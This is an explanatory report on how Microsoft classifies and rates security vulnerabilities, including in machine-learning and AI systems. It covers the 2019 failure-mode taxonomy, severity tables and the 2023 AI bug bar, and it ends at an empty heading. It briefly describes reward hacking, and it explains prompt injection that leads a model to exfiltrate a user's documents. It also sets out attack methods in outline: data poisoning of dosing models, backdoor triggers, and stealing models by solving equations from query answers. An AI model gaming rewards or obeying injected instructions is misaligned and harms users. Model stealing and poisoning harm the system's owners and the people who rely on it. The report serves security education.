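# Microsoft's taxonomies and severity ratings for vulnerabilities in AI systems

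## How Microsoft rates software vulnerabilities

Since 2019, Microsoft has published documents that name the ways an AI system can fail, set out which of those failures the company treats as security vulnerabilities, and rate how serious each vulnerability is. Their vocabulary comes largely from ordinary software security, where a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security as the vendor defines it. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives reports of such flaws, rates them, and replies to the people who sent them. It had done this for Windows for years before it published a separate rating table for AI systems in 2023, and the AI table is hard to follow without understanding the older system.

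### Reporting and triage

On 24 January 2026, a researcher told MSRC about a flaw in Microsoft Teams, the company's workplace chat program, involving access to posts in channels. The flaw worked across tenants, meaning across the boundary between one customer organisation's data and another's. Alweys blog's *How to Report Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) is the researcher's own account of the case, from the report to the fix 27 days later.

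Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines* lists what a report should include: the type of issue, the product and version, any special configuration, step-by-step instructions for reproducing the bug on a fresh install, proof-of-concept code, and an explanation of how an attacker could use the flaw. The triage team then checks whether the report describes a security vulnerability, which Microsoft says typically takes up to two US business days.

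That check relies on Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, which adopts the wording of MITRE, the organisation whose rules for vulnerability records Microsoft follows. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry drawn from US government guidance, explains the three terms. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that people can access and use it reliably and promptly. MSRC does not count a bug as a vulnerability if it damages none of the three, however much trouble it causes.

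For Windows, Microsoft also asks whether a flaw violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to justify an update. If the answer to either question is no, by default Microsoft will only consider a fix for a later version. Microsoft also decides what counts as a boundary. It lists User Account Control, the prompt that asks a user to approve a system-wide change, as a "defense-in-depth" feature, meaning an extra layer with known limits. It does not normally issue updates for ways around this prompt, even though the prompt looks like a security barrier.

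A report that passes triage gets a case number and a case manager. MSRC staff then try to reproduce the bug and rate its severity, which can take from a few days to two weeks.

### Threat classes and bug bars

MSRC rates a bug by looking it up in a bug bar, a published table that assigns a severity rating to each type of vulnerability. Much of the Windows bug bar follows a scheme called STRIDE, named after the initials of six classes of threat. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* defines them roughly as follows.

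| Threat class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using another person's identity, for example their username and password |
| Tampering | Maliciously changing data, in storage or on its way between computers |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it, when nobody can prove otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not have it |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable or unusable for its legitimate users |
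| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than the system's rules allow |

Microsoft's engineers use the same six classes at the design stage as a checklist of what might go wrong. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends the list for novices but warns that it may miss design flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch.

The bug bar can give different ratings to flaws of the same class. In the Windows bug bar, for example, Microsoft rates denial of service on an ordinary PC as Important if a web page leaves the machine unable to start again, Moderate if a Word document crashes the whole machine, and Low if a picture file crashes only the photo viewer. The rating also depends on what the victim has to do. Clicking a link in an email counts as normal use, but typing in a web address or clicking through a warning counts as "extensive" user interaction.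 This can lower the rating of a flaw that runs the attacker's code from Critical to Important, but no lower. If an attacker can combine a minor flaw with something the product does by design to reach a worse class of outcome, MSRC rates the flaw at the worse class.

The server and client parts of the Windows table have no row for repudiation, but have one for security feature bypass, which is not one of the six STRIDE categories. The closest match to repudiation is in Microsoft's separate bug bar for online services, which rates tampering with certain logs as Important.

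### What the four ratings lead to

Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System* defines the four severity ratings and advises customers how quickly to install an update with each rating. MSRC's account of its own process explains what happens to the vulnerability report.

| Rating | Definition, shortened | Advice to customers | MSRC's handling of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An attacker could run code without any action by the user, as a network worm does | Install immediately | Goes to engineers for a fix |
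| Important | An attacker could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of user data, or disrupt processing | Install at the earliest opportunity | Goes to engineers for a fix |
| Moderate | Something substantially limits the impact, such as a login requirement or an unusual configuration | Consider installing | Normally closed without a fix |
| Low | The nature of the affected component comprehensively limits the impact | Evaluate whether to install | Normally closed without a fix |

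For the person reporting a bug, the most important boundary is therefore between Important and Moderate. Microsoft undertakes to "always prioritize" a fix for vulnerabilities rated Important or higher. If the rating is lower, the case manager writes to the researcher and closes the case, and the researcher's portal shows the status "Complete". Microsoft notes that this status does not mean the vulnerability has been fixed, but the company may still take the report into account in a future release.

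Microsoft rates each vulnerability by the worst theoretical outcome of an attack, regardless of how likely an attack is. It uses a separate Exploitability Index to estimate the chance that working attack code will appear within thirty days of the update.

### The four data classes

A flaw in Windows sits on the customer's own machine. A flaw in an online service sits on Microsoft's, next to data belonging to many customers, and here the rating depends heavily on what data the flaw exposes. In its bug bar for online services Microsoft sorts data into four classes, which it later reused for AI systems:

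- **Highly Confidential:** data whose exposure, alteration or destruction would do significant harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. Examples are payment data, customer data and software tokens (the digital keys that keep a user signed in).
- **Confidential:** data whose exposure would do moderate harm, such as confidential source code or business account data.
- **General:** business data not meant for the public, such as a postcode with no person attached to it.
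- **Public:** data meant for everyone, such as open source code or announced financial results.

The rating for improper access control, the type of flaw in the Teams case, depends on the class of data exposed. The same programming mistake, failing to check who is requesting the data, could therefore receive any of four ratings. The flaw is Critical if it exposes another customer's sensitive data, which is classed as Highly Confidential. It is Important if an ordinary user can read data intended for privileged users, which is Confidential. It is Moderate if an ordinary user can view non-sensitive data without permission, which falls in the General class. The table's Low example, in the Public class, involves non-sensitive data that was still not supposed to be public.

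MSRC also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a flaw's class alone does not determine its rating. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's script in a visitor's browser. Microsoft's Critical and Important examples of it both expose the tokens or cookies that keep a visitor logged in, but only the Critical one works without any action from the victim.

Microsoft defines the two upper classes by harm to the business and the people connected with it. As a result, real-time location data is in General, alongside the anonymous postcode. That seems reasonable for the position of a delivery van but not for that of a person hiding from someone, although Microsoft reserves the right to make exceptions case by case.

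### Fix, CVE and public advisory

Once MSRC has rated a flaw Important or Critical, the product's engineers prepare a fix, which usually takes longer than any other stage. Meanwhile, a separate team decides whether the researcher has earned a bounty, a cash reward for the report. Many fixes come out on "Patch Tuesday", the second Tuesday of the month. Once the fix is out, the researcher may discuss the flaw publicly.

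A flaw that Microsoft announces gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier for that one vulnerability. The Teams flaw became CVE-2026-21535. Microsoft is one of the organisations that can assign these numbers, so it issues them for flaws in its own products. Cloud companies used to say nothing about flaws they had fixed on their own servers, reasoning that customers had nothing to install. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft promised to start issuing CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers don't need to do anything.

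Microsoft made no such promise for flaws below that level. In November 2025, the Teams researcher had reported another cross-tenant flaw, this one in the tags that Teams users put on groups of colleagues. Microsoft fixed it in 67 days but issued no CVE, so a count of Microsoft's CVEs leaves out some of the flaws it has fixed. The Alweys blog suggests that the flaw may have revealed no content, or affected only certain configurations. If that is right, the two cases differ in a way that the data classes are meant to capture.

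The advisory appears in an online catalogue, the Security Update Guide. According to Microsoft's *Security Update Guide FAQs*, an entry gives the threat class (labelled "impact"), the severity rating, a CVSS score, the Exploitability Index, and whether anyone had disclosed or exploited the flaw before the update came out.

### Why the CVSS score can disagree

CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is an industry formula that scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10. A US non-profit called FIRST owns it. An analyst fills in eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network or needs physical contact, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker must already hold, and whether a user has to do something. A fifth, called scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component to resources under a different security authority. The last three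 grade the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. The formula turns these into a base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case. Optional metrics can then adjust the score for changes over time, such as the release of attack code or a patch, and for one organisation's own set-up. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the National Vulnerability Database (the US government's catalogue of CVEs), gives the bands as Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. It also states that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk".

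Filling in the metrics takes judgement. The Teams researcher thought that the attacker needed a basic account, that the loss of confidentiality was low and that the scope changed, which gives a score of 6.4, or Medium. Microsoft decided that the attacker needed no account, that the loss of confidentiality was high and that the scope did not change, which gives 8.2, or High. The adjusted score was lower, at 7.1, because a fix existed and no attack code was known.

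Microsoft has published CVSS details for every vulnerability since November 2020, as its *Vulnerability Descriptions in the New Version of the Security Update Guide* (2020) announced, but it also kept its own four ratings. The two systems can give different results because CVSS combines separate properties of a flaw, while a bug bar matches the flaw to a described scenario. In October 2025 Microsoft patched CVE-2025-55315, a flaw in its web framework ASP.NET Core that lets an attacker hide one web request inside another to get past security checks. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-55315* (2025) lists a CVSS score of 9.9, well inside that scale's Critical band, and a Microsoft rating of Important.

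Barry Dorrans, who manages security for the .NET platform at Microsoft, explained the score in a comment that appears in InfoQ's *Microsoft Patches Critical ASP.NET Core Vulnerability with 9.9 Severity Score* (2025). Dorrans wrote that the score for ASP.NET Core alone would be "nowhere near that high", but that Microsoft scores the flaw by what it might do to applications built on the framework. Microsoft's *Understanding CVE-2025-55315* (2025) says that not every application is vulnerable and that the score reflects the most severe potential impact "to encourage timely updates". Microsoft's criteria can also explain the lower rating. The company reserves Critical mainly for attacks that run code without the user's involvement, and this flaw was a bypass of a security feature, which the Windows bug bar rates Important.

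The security company Tripwire compared Microsoft's severity ratings with CVSS scores for 5,926 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2024. The average CVSS score was 7.3 for Critical flaws, 7.0 for Important, 6.6 for Moderate and 4.9 for Low, so the order agrees but the top three averages are close together. Microsoft rated 80.7 percent of the flaws Important, which gives administrators little help in deciding what to patch first. Attackers had exploited 19 of the 735 Critical flaws, under 3 percent, and 13 of the 127 Moderate ones, about 10 percent. MSRC normally closes Moderate reports without a fix, so those that reach an advisory are probably an unusual group, and some may be there because attackers were already using them. The higher exploitation rate therefore doesn't show that Moderate flaws are more dangerous.

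### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Attacks on AI systems introduced some new terms to Microsoft's vulnerability ratings. A prompt is the text a user gives to a language model, and prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input that make it act against the wishes of its operator or user. In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft often calls XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack), the attacker plants the instructions in something the model will read on another person's behalf, such as an email or a web page. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and the attacker is the person typing it. Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* gives the example of someone who coaxes a customer-service tool into writing offensive content.

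Microsoft (2025) points out that any text in a model's input is there to influence the output, and counts an indirect injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact. Hidden text on a web page that only changes the tone of a summary would not normally qualify. It would qualify if it made the model find a user's private documents and send their contents to the attacker, because that breaks confidentiality.

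## The 2019 taxonomy of machine-learning failures and its first severity ratings

Microsoft's first list of the ways AI systems fail was *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019). It predates the chatbots that made prompt injection and jailbreaking familiar, and it includes neither attack. Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues were thinking mostly of systems that classify or predict, such as a program that looks for disease in X-rays or a spam filter. These systems use machine learning, which means a program works out its own rules from examples (the training data) instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The finished set of rules is the model.

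Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft and three at Harvard, mostly at its Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. They noted that researchers had published more than 200 papers on attacks against machine learning in two years, more than engineers could keep up with, let alone lawyers and policymakers. They therefore drew up a single list of 17 failure modes, covering both attacks and accidents, which other researchers had already listed separately. In 11 of them, an attacker deliberately makes the system fail. In the other six, there is no attacker, and the system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

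### The 11 attacks

For each attack, Kumar and colleagues recorded which of confidentiality, integrity and availability it compromises. They also recorded whether it violates the "traditional technological notion of access/authorization", that is, whether the attacker does something the system's permissions forbid.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Compromises | Violates access rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
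| Perturbation | Alters an input slightly to get the answer they want | Integrity | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training data so that the finished model predicts wrongly | Integrity | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features of the training data through careful queries | Confidentiality | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
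| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers to queries | Confidentiality | No |
| Reprogramming | Uses crafted queries to make the model do a task its creator never intended | Integrity, availability | No |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | Makes a real object that the model misreads | Integrity | No |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Supplies a rigged algorithm, then extracts the customer's data from the model | Confidentiality | Yes |
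| Attacking the supply chain | Tampers with a shared model that other people download | Integrity | Yes |
| Backdoor | Trains a model for a client that behaves well until a secret trigger appears | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary bug in code that the system relies on | All three | Yes |

Most of the examples come from research. One team designed sunglasses that stopped a face-recognition system from recognising the wearer. Another got an image classifier to count squares, and suggested that a spammer could use the same method to make someone else's online photo service solve image CAPTCHAs. A third team built a street-sign classifier with a backdoor that made it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign only when the stop sign had a special sticker.

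The main example from outside the laboratory is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft ran on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned partly from its conversations, so hostile users could poison it just by talking to it.

The taxonomy also distinguishes attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the answers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the learning algorithm or has the model's source code.

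### Six failures with no attacker

Two of the unintentional failures occur in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and receives a numerical reward for good results. Reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't quite match what the designers wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for picking up dirt might tip the dirt out and pick it up again. Side effects are damage the system does while pursuing its goal. Kumar and colleagues quote the example of a robot that knocks over a vase in its path while moving a box across a room, because its reward depends only on the box.

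Distributional shift occurs when a system operates in conditions unlike those it was trained in. In one experiment, researchers trained two reinforcement-learning systems to cross a simulated world without touching lava. Both learned to do this, but they failed to avoid the lava after the researchers moved it slightly.

Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that the model still gets wrong, which people find by deliberately searching for its mistakes. Common corruption covers fog, noise, tilting, zooming and changes of brightness, all of which can make an image classifier much less accurate. The last item is incomplete testing, where the developers never tried the system in the conditions it would have to work in, such as when the wind has knocked down a stop sign. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who consider a fallen sign more realistic than an attacker tampering with a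 car's visual input.

For all six failures, the taxonomy lists "Safety of the system" in the column where other entries name confidentiality, integrity or availability. MSRC only counts something as a vulnerability if it harms one of those three properties, so going by the taxonomy's labels, MSRC would not rate these failures.

### Poisoned doses and a copied credit model

Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow range of safe and useful doses, so a wrong prediction can be serious. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked models that predict a patient's dose from demographic and other information. Training such a model finds the formula with the smallest overall error across the patients in the data. The researchers added malicious records to the data. Training treated these records like real ones and adjusted the formula to fit them too. The distorted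 formula predicted wrong doses for patients whose own details were accurate.

Kumar and colleagues report that a poisoning rate of 8 percent changed the dose by 75.06 percent for half of the patients. Someone who needs 5 milligrams a day would get about 1.2 or 8.8 milligrams. In the original paper, the strongest attack changed half of the patients' doses by 139.31 percent on average, and the doses of a tenth of these patients by 359 percent. That attack takes longer and requires more knowledge of the model. A simpler statistical attack needs very little knowledge and still worked reasonably well.

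*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* omits defences because they depend on the system. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) revisits the warfarin case with 2 percent of the records malicious. Even this share caused some patients to receive unacceptable doses, but a defence called iTrim significantly reduced their number.

The credit example involves stealing the model itself. Amazon and BigML offered machine learning as an online service, in which a customer sends in the details of a case and gets back a prediction, often with a probability attached. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that these answers can give the model away. One common type, the logistic model, takes *d* inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b* and turns the total into a probability *p*:

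p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

The same formula can also take this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

An attacker who chooses the inputs and sees the exact probability therefore gets one linear equation per query. There are *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them all. For a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of branching questions, the attacker instead varies the inputs and looks for the points where the answer changes, which show where the tree branches.

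On BigML, the researchers took about ten minutes and 1,150 queries to copy a model that labels people as good or bad credit risks. An attacker with a copy no longer has to pay for the original, and can study the copy to learn about the training data or find inputs that fool the original. Hiding the model's probabilities weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker can still train a rougher copy on the labels alone.

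### Attacks that break no access rule

Copying the credit model is one of the seven attacks marked "no" in the access column. Kumar and colleagues give only a yes or no in the version on Microsoft's website, but they give reasons in the longer version. Here, the attacker needs no special privileges and sends queries just as a legitimate user would. Their wording is tentative: "Technologically, it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system".

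The four yes answers are less certain than they appear in the table. Kumar and colleagues add that a malicious provider who recovers training data may or may not create an access problem, depending on the contract with the customer. They say that planting malicious code in a public collection of models "feels like" a violation, but they doubt that it fits existing law. They ask whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, would cover it, and whether a developer who unknowingly used the model would be liable to customers. They justify the yes for software dependencies by saying that a trusted party is misusing its access, but the adversary in their example, who submits a corrupt image to trigger a bug, need not be a trusted party.

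The column matters because ordinary security work relies heavily on permission. Engineers can usually fix a flaw like the one in Teams by making the program check who is asking. A person who copies a credit model, however, is allowed to send all 1,150 queries. The service answers each one correctly, and the harm comes from all of them together, so there is no missing check for an engineer to add. The owner can limit the number of queries or round off the probabilities, but then honest customers get less too.

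A related problem is that the table lists perturbation attacks as compromising integrity, which Kumar and colleagues define as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the machine-learning system. Somebody who submits an altered X-ray has modified the X-ray but not the model, so by that definition the attack does not compromise integrity.

A broader definition of vulnerability avoids this problem. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where a vulnerability is whatever allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A company can have an implicit policy against customers rebuilding its model from the answers, even if it never wrote that policy down. The drawback is that whether an attack reveals a vulnerability then depends on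 the vendor's policy, which the vendor may not have thought about until somebody reports the problem. The rules for CVE numbers already allow this, since an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, even if others disagree.

Spring and colleagues also argue that the 11 attacks are types of weakness, like the entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the ways software goes wrong. "Buffer overflow" is one entry, and many CVEs can be examples of it. The catalogue had one entry for machine learning, which matches perturbation, so by their count it needed at least ten more.

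Rating the 11 attacks by type is consistent with how a bug bar works, but some of the types apply too widely. The CERT Coordination Center had published a note warning that an attacker can cause arbitrary misclassification in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. If nearly every image classifier has the weakness, knowing that a product has it doesn't help MSRC much in deciding whether to act on a report.

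It is also unclear how to repair a vulnerable model. Microsoft took Tay offline, but Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that this may be impossible for a model that runs on customers' own devices. They add that nobody knows how to confirm that a "patched" model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the vulnerability.

### How developers and lawyers read the list

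After writing a first version of the taxonomy in 2018, the researchers worked with security and machine-learning teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments to find out how people would use it. They call this a usability study but published no figures from it. Their main finding was that software developers and lawyers kept translating the new failures into attacks they already knew, such as data exfiltration (stealing data from a system).

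The authors saw this as a problem and revised the document to show more clearly how machine-learning failures differ from traditional ones. The access column is one result. Someone who takes "model stealing" to mean the theft of a file, for example, will look for an intruder when there wasn't one.

The interviews in *Adversarial Machine Learning* show how new the subject was to developers and security personnel. Microsoft staff spoke to both groups at 28 organisations, and 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer did not secure their machine-learning systems. One security analyst said that their main threats were still targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

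The interviewers then asked which of the 11 attacks would hurt each organisation most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model stealing with six, model inversion and backdoors with four each, membership inference with three, and adversarial examples with two. The other five attacks got none. The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. Some respondents had Tay in mind. The interviewers suggest that attacks on physical objects ranked low because none of the organisations made things like cars or drones.

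### Ratings by traditional parallel

The first severity ratings for these attacks appeared in a companion document, also from November 2019. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is a guide for Microsoft's security design reviews. It lists questions for reviewers to ask, such as "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?", and then describes the 11 attacks with examples and defences. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect it and developers relied on public datasets that nobody vetted.

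Kumar also co-wrote the guide with three others. Even so, it compares attacks with something familiar, as the developers and lawyers in the usability study had done. Under the heading "Traditional Parallels", nearly every attack has a counterpart from ordinary software security, followed by a severity rating. The guide splits perturbation into four variants and poisoning into two.

| Attack | Traditional parallel | Severity |
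|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: targeted misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Perturbation: source/target misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Perturbation: random misclassification | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Perturbation: confidence reduction | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Targeted poisoning | A trojaned host, from which the attacker persists on the network | Critical |
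| Indiscriminate poisoning | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |
| Model inversion | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; Critical for sensitive or personal data |
| Membership inference | Data privacy | None: "a privacy issue, not a security issue" |
| Model stealing | Read-only tampering with system data, or targeted disclosure of high-value information | Important for security-sensitive models; otherwise Moderate |
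| Reprogramming | None: "an abuse scenario" | Important to Critical |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data; otherwise Moderate |
| Attacking the supply chain | Compromise of a third-party non-security dependency; an app store that unknowingly hosts malware | Critical |
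| Backdoor | Compromise of a third-party security dependency, a software update mechanism or a certificate authority | Critical |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Compromised open-source dependency, or a web server vulnerability | Variable, up to Critical |

The severity ratings rely heavily on a loose comparison with elevation of privilege. Marshall and colleagues justify the comparison for targeted perturbation by saying that the "attacker is now in control of your model", but they say earlier that the result of perturbation "isn't necessarily an access violation" or an elevation of privilege. Altering an image gets an attacker a wrong answer about that image, whereas taking over an administrator's account lets the attacker do whatever the administrator can.

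A single wrong answer can be disastrous if the model is screening for malware and trivial if it is sorting holiday photos, but the guide rates both Critical. In its later classification for AI systems, MSRC made severity depend on how a product uses the manipulated answer.

These ratings give odd results for the taxonomy's two main examples. The strongest warfarin attack is meant to make the model's errors as large as possible, without singling out particular patients. It seems to count as indiscriminate poisoning, which is rated Important because it resembles denial of service, regardless of the harm to patients. In the guide's example of targeted poisoning, which is rated Critical, someone submits antivirus software as malware until a model learns to block it. A reader could conclude that disabling an antivirus program is worse than giving half of a hospital's patients the wrong dose of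 a blood thinner. Marshall and colleagues would surely disagree, because elsewhere in the guide they call any scenario that could physically harm users a "catastrophic risk".

The guide's examples of models that matter for security are those that detect spam, malware and unusual network activity. The credit model, which scores borrowers, is presumably not in this group, so copying it would be rated Moderate, which normally means no fix.

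Some of the ratings are hard to reconcile with each other. Using model inversion to recover personal data is Critical when an outsider does it, but a malicious provider recovering personal data from a customer's model is only Important, although the victims lose the same thing to someone they trusted. Reprogramming is rated Important to Critical, although according to the text beside it, Microsoft would be more likely to disable the offender's account than to open a security incident. Marshall and colleagues were evidently less sure of their parallel for model stealing than the rating beside it suggests. They put a question mark after it, and "read-only tampering" is close to a contradiction, since tampering means changing data.

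Membership inference is the only attack without a security rating. Marshall and colleagues say Microsoft's privacy staff should handle it because the attacker learns that a record was in the training data but doesn't see the data itself. That reasoning works for a list of film ratings, but if a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, knowing that a person's record was in the data reveals the diagnosis. MSRC later changed its position, and Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) lists membership inference as a type of vulnerability.

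### The bug bar supplement

The same four people, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), also wrote a supplement to Microsoft's ordinary bug bar for staff who triage reports about machine learning. It lists nine threats instead of 11. Backdoors and malicious providers share an entry, and the exploitation of software dependencies is left out, presumably because the ordinary bug bar already covers it. The supplement includes membership inference, although the guide from the same month says this isn't a security issue.

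The taxonomy describes the bug bar as giving each machine-learning vulnerability a rating, "such as critical, important". The supplement on Microsoft's website now describes each threat without rating it, and refers readers to MSRC's AI severity classification for severity levels. That classification did not exist until August 2023, so Microsoft has edited the page since 2019 and probably removed the ratings. The threat-modelling guide still has its ratings, and anyone who reads both documents today could take those ratings for current policy.

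The supplement also omits all six unintentional failures. Marshall and colleagues explain that it "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors" that would lead to a security incident or a fix. This scope is reasonable for a security team's triage table, and MSRC's later classification for AI systems likewise covers only what someone could exploit.

But leaving accidents unrated undoes part of the taxonomy's purpose, which was to put attacks and accidents side by side. Suppose a driverless car runs a stop sign. If someone shone coloured light on the sign so that the car's cameras misread it, the guide's rating is Critical. If the wind blew the sign down and nobody had tested the car on a junction with a missing sign, there is no rating, although people in the crossing traffic face the same danger. An engineer who prioritises work by severity would see only the attack.

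### Objections from threat modelling and system safety

Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, welcomed the three documents in January 2020 but had several complaints. In his review, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), he calls the access column "a poster child for why diagrams are so helpful". Kumar and colleagues say that an attacker needs no special privileges to add noise to an X-ray. Shostack sketched how an X-ray system might work and concluded that the attacker would need write permission for the clinical data store to put the altered image back. Altering the image is also tampering, which was already one of the STRIDE threat classes.

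Which of them is right depends on the system. If patients upload their own scans to an app, the answer is no, because anyone can submit an altered one. In Shostack's hospital, the answer is yes. The answer for poisoning also varies, because anyone with a Twitter account could talk to Tay, but few people can add records to a hospital's warfarin data. The column therefore describes an attack on a particular system, but the taxonomy doesn't specify which one. Shostack suggested either drawing the system, with the attacker's position marked, or defining "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely.

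Shostack was also surprised that the documents contained so little about bias, such as face recognition that works less well for some races, or software for screening job applicants that marks people down for their names. Distributional shift doesn't cover all such cases, because a model can learn a bias from data that represents the world accurately. The guide includes a question about how reviewers handle "overtly biased data, such as from trolls", but this treats bias as something that an attacker introduces. Three of the eight review questions about harm to customers concern trolling or bad publicity, and Shostack thought that Tay had influenced them too much. Shostack acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias at some other stage before a product ships.

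The objection about bias is more serious for a system of severity ratings. A diagram would fix the access column, but a biased hiring model involves no attacker, violates no permissions and may be doing exactly what it learned from its training data. Even if Kumar and colleagues had added bias as an eighteenth failure mode, it would have been classed as an unintentional failure and received no rating.

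A different complaint came from system-safety engineering, where "failure mode" is an established term. In *Failure Modes in ML*, posted to a mailing list for the field, Pai (2019) observed that many of the taxonomy's items are failures of a machine-learning component, while others are failures in the process of developing it that could cause the component to fail. Pai asked whether combining the two was common.

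The taxonomy lists some causes and their effects as separate failures, most clearly incomplete testing and distributional shift. Developers leave testing incomplete, and the system later suffers from distributional shift, often as a result. If a hospital buys a model that nobody tested on its type of scanner, and the model then misreads the scans, the failure fits both entries. Anyone using the taxonomy to count incidents would have to choose one. The severity ratings have the same problem with attacks, since poisoning is a way of producing misclassification and the guide rates both.

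### From the taxonomy to MITRE ATLAS

The categories seem to have been used more widely than the ratings. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers readers to the taxonomy for its 11 categories of attack. Scoring still seemed unsettled, even to people at Microsoft. In the 2020 interview study, Kumar and colleagues wrote that it was "not clear how ML vulnerabilities should be scored". Kumar and Marshall, who both worked on that study, had helped write a guide with many severity ratings only a few months earlier.

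*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) stated that recent work offered no method for quantifying the severity of such attacks. The paper proposes a formula modelled on CVSS, with weights based on security experts' rankings of an attack's attributes. The formula builds a score from separate properties of the attack, whereas in the guide, Marshall and colleagues looked for the closest familiar vulnerability and gave the attack a similar rating.

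The interview study also recommended a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of the tactics and techniques of real attackers. Microsoft and MITRE released such a catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, later in 2020, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. It is mainly for security analysts and uses ATT&CK's layout so that they don't have to learn a new one. Microsoft listed the taxonomy, the guide and the bug bar as earlier work in the same effort.

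The matrix follows an attack through its stages, unlike a list of separate failure modes. Microsoft and MITRE included only techniques they had found to work against systems in real use. They reported that attackers combine traditional methods such as phishing with attacks on the model, and that they usually steal a model to find inputs that get past the original. The guide's rating for model stealing therefore looks low in some cases. MSRC's rule for Windows is to rate a minor flaw by the worse outcome it can lead to, but the guide has no equivalent rule.

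MITRE has since renamed the matrix ATLAS and collects case studies alongside the techniques. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, as of September 2022, only one of these cases, Tay, was an attack in the wild that resembled a standard research attack. The count predates the public release of ChatGPT and the prompt injection attacks that followed. Microsoft still directs companies to ATLAS for techniques that target training data and the steps that prepare it.

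## The severity classification for AI systems, 2023 to 2026

On 8 August 2023, Microsoft announced a bug bar for AI systems, the *Microsoft Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. Earlier that year the company had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and its 2019 documents did not cover prompt injection. MSRC no longer looks for the closest traditional attack and copies its rating, as it did under the 2019 guide. For most flaws, it now considers what the attacker gains and who is harmed.

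The classification supplements the older bug bars. If somebody downloads a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft treats this as ordinary information disclosure. Changing the stored weights is tampering, and making a model respond slowly is denial of service. The AI classification is for attacks that work through the model itself or its training, and it applies to language models, image classifiers and other kinds of AI.

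In 2023 Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems had three categories. In inference manipulation, the attacker manipulates the model's response to a particular request. In model manipulation, the attacker corrupts the model during training. In inferential information disclosure, the attacker uses the model's answers to infer confidential information. Microsoft has since removed model manipulation, leaving only the other two.

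### Manipulated responses

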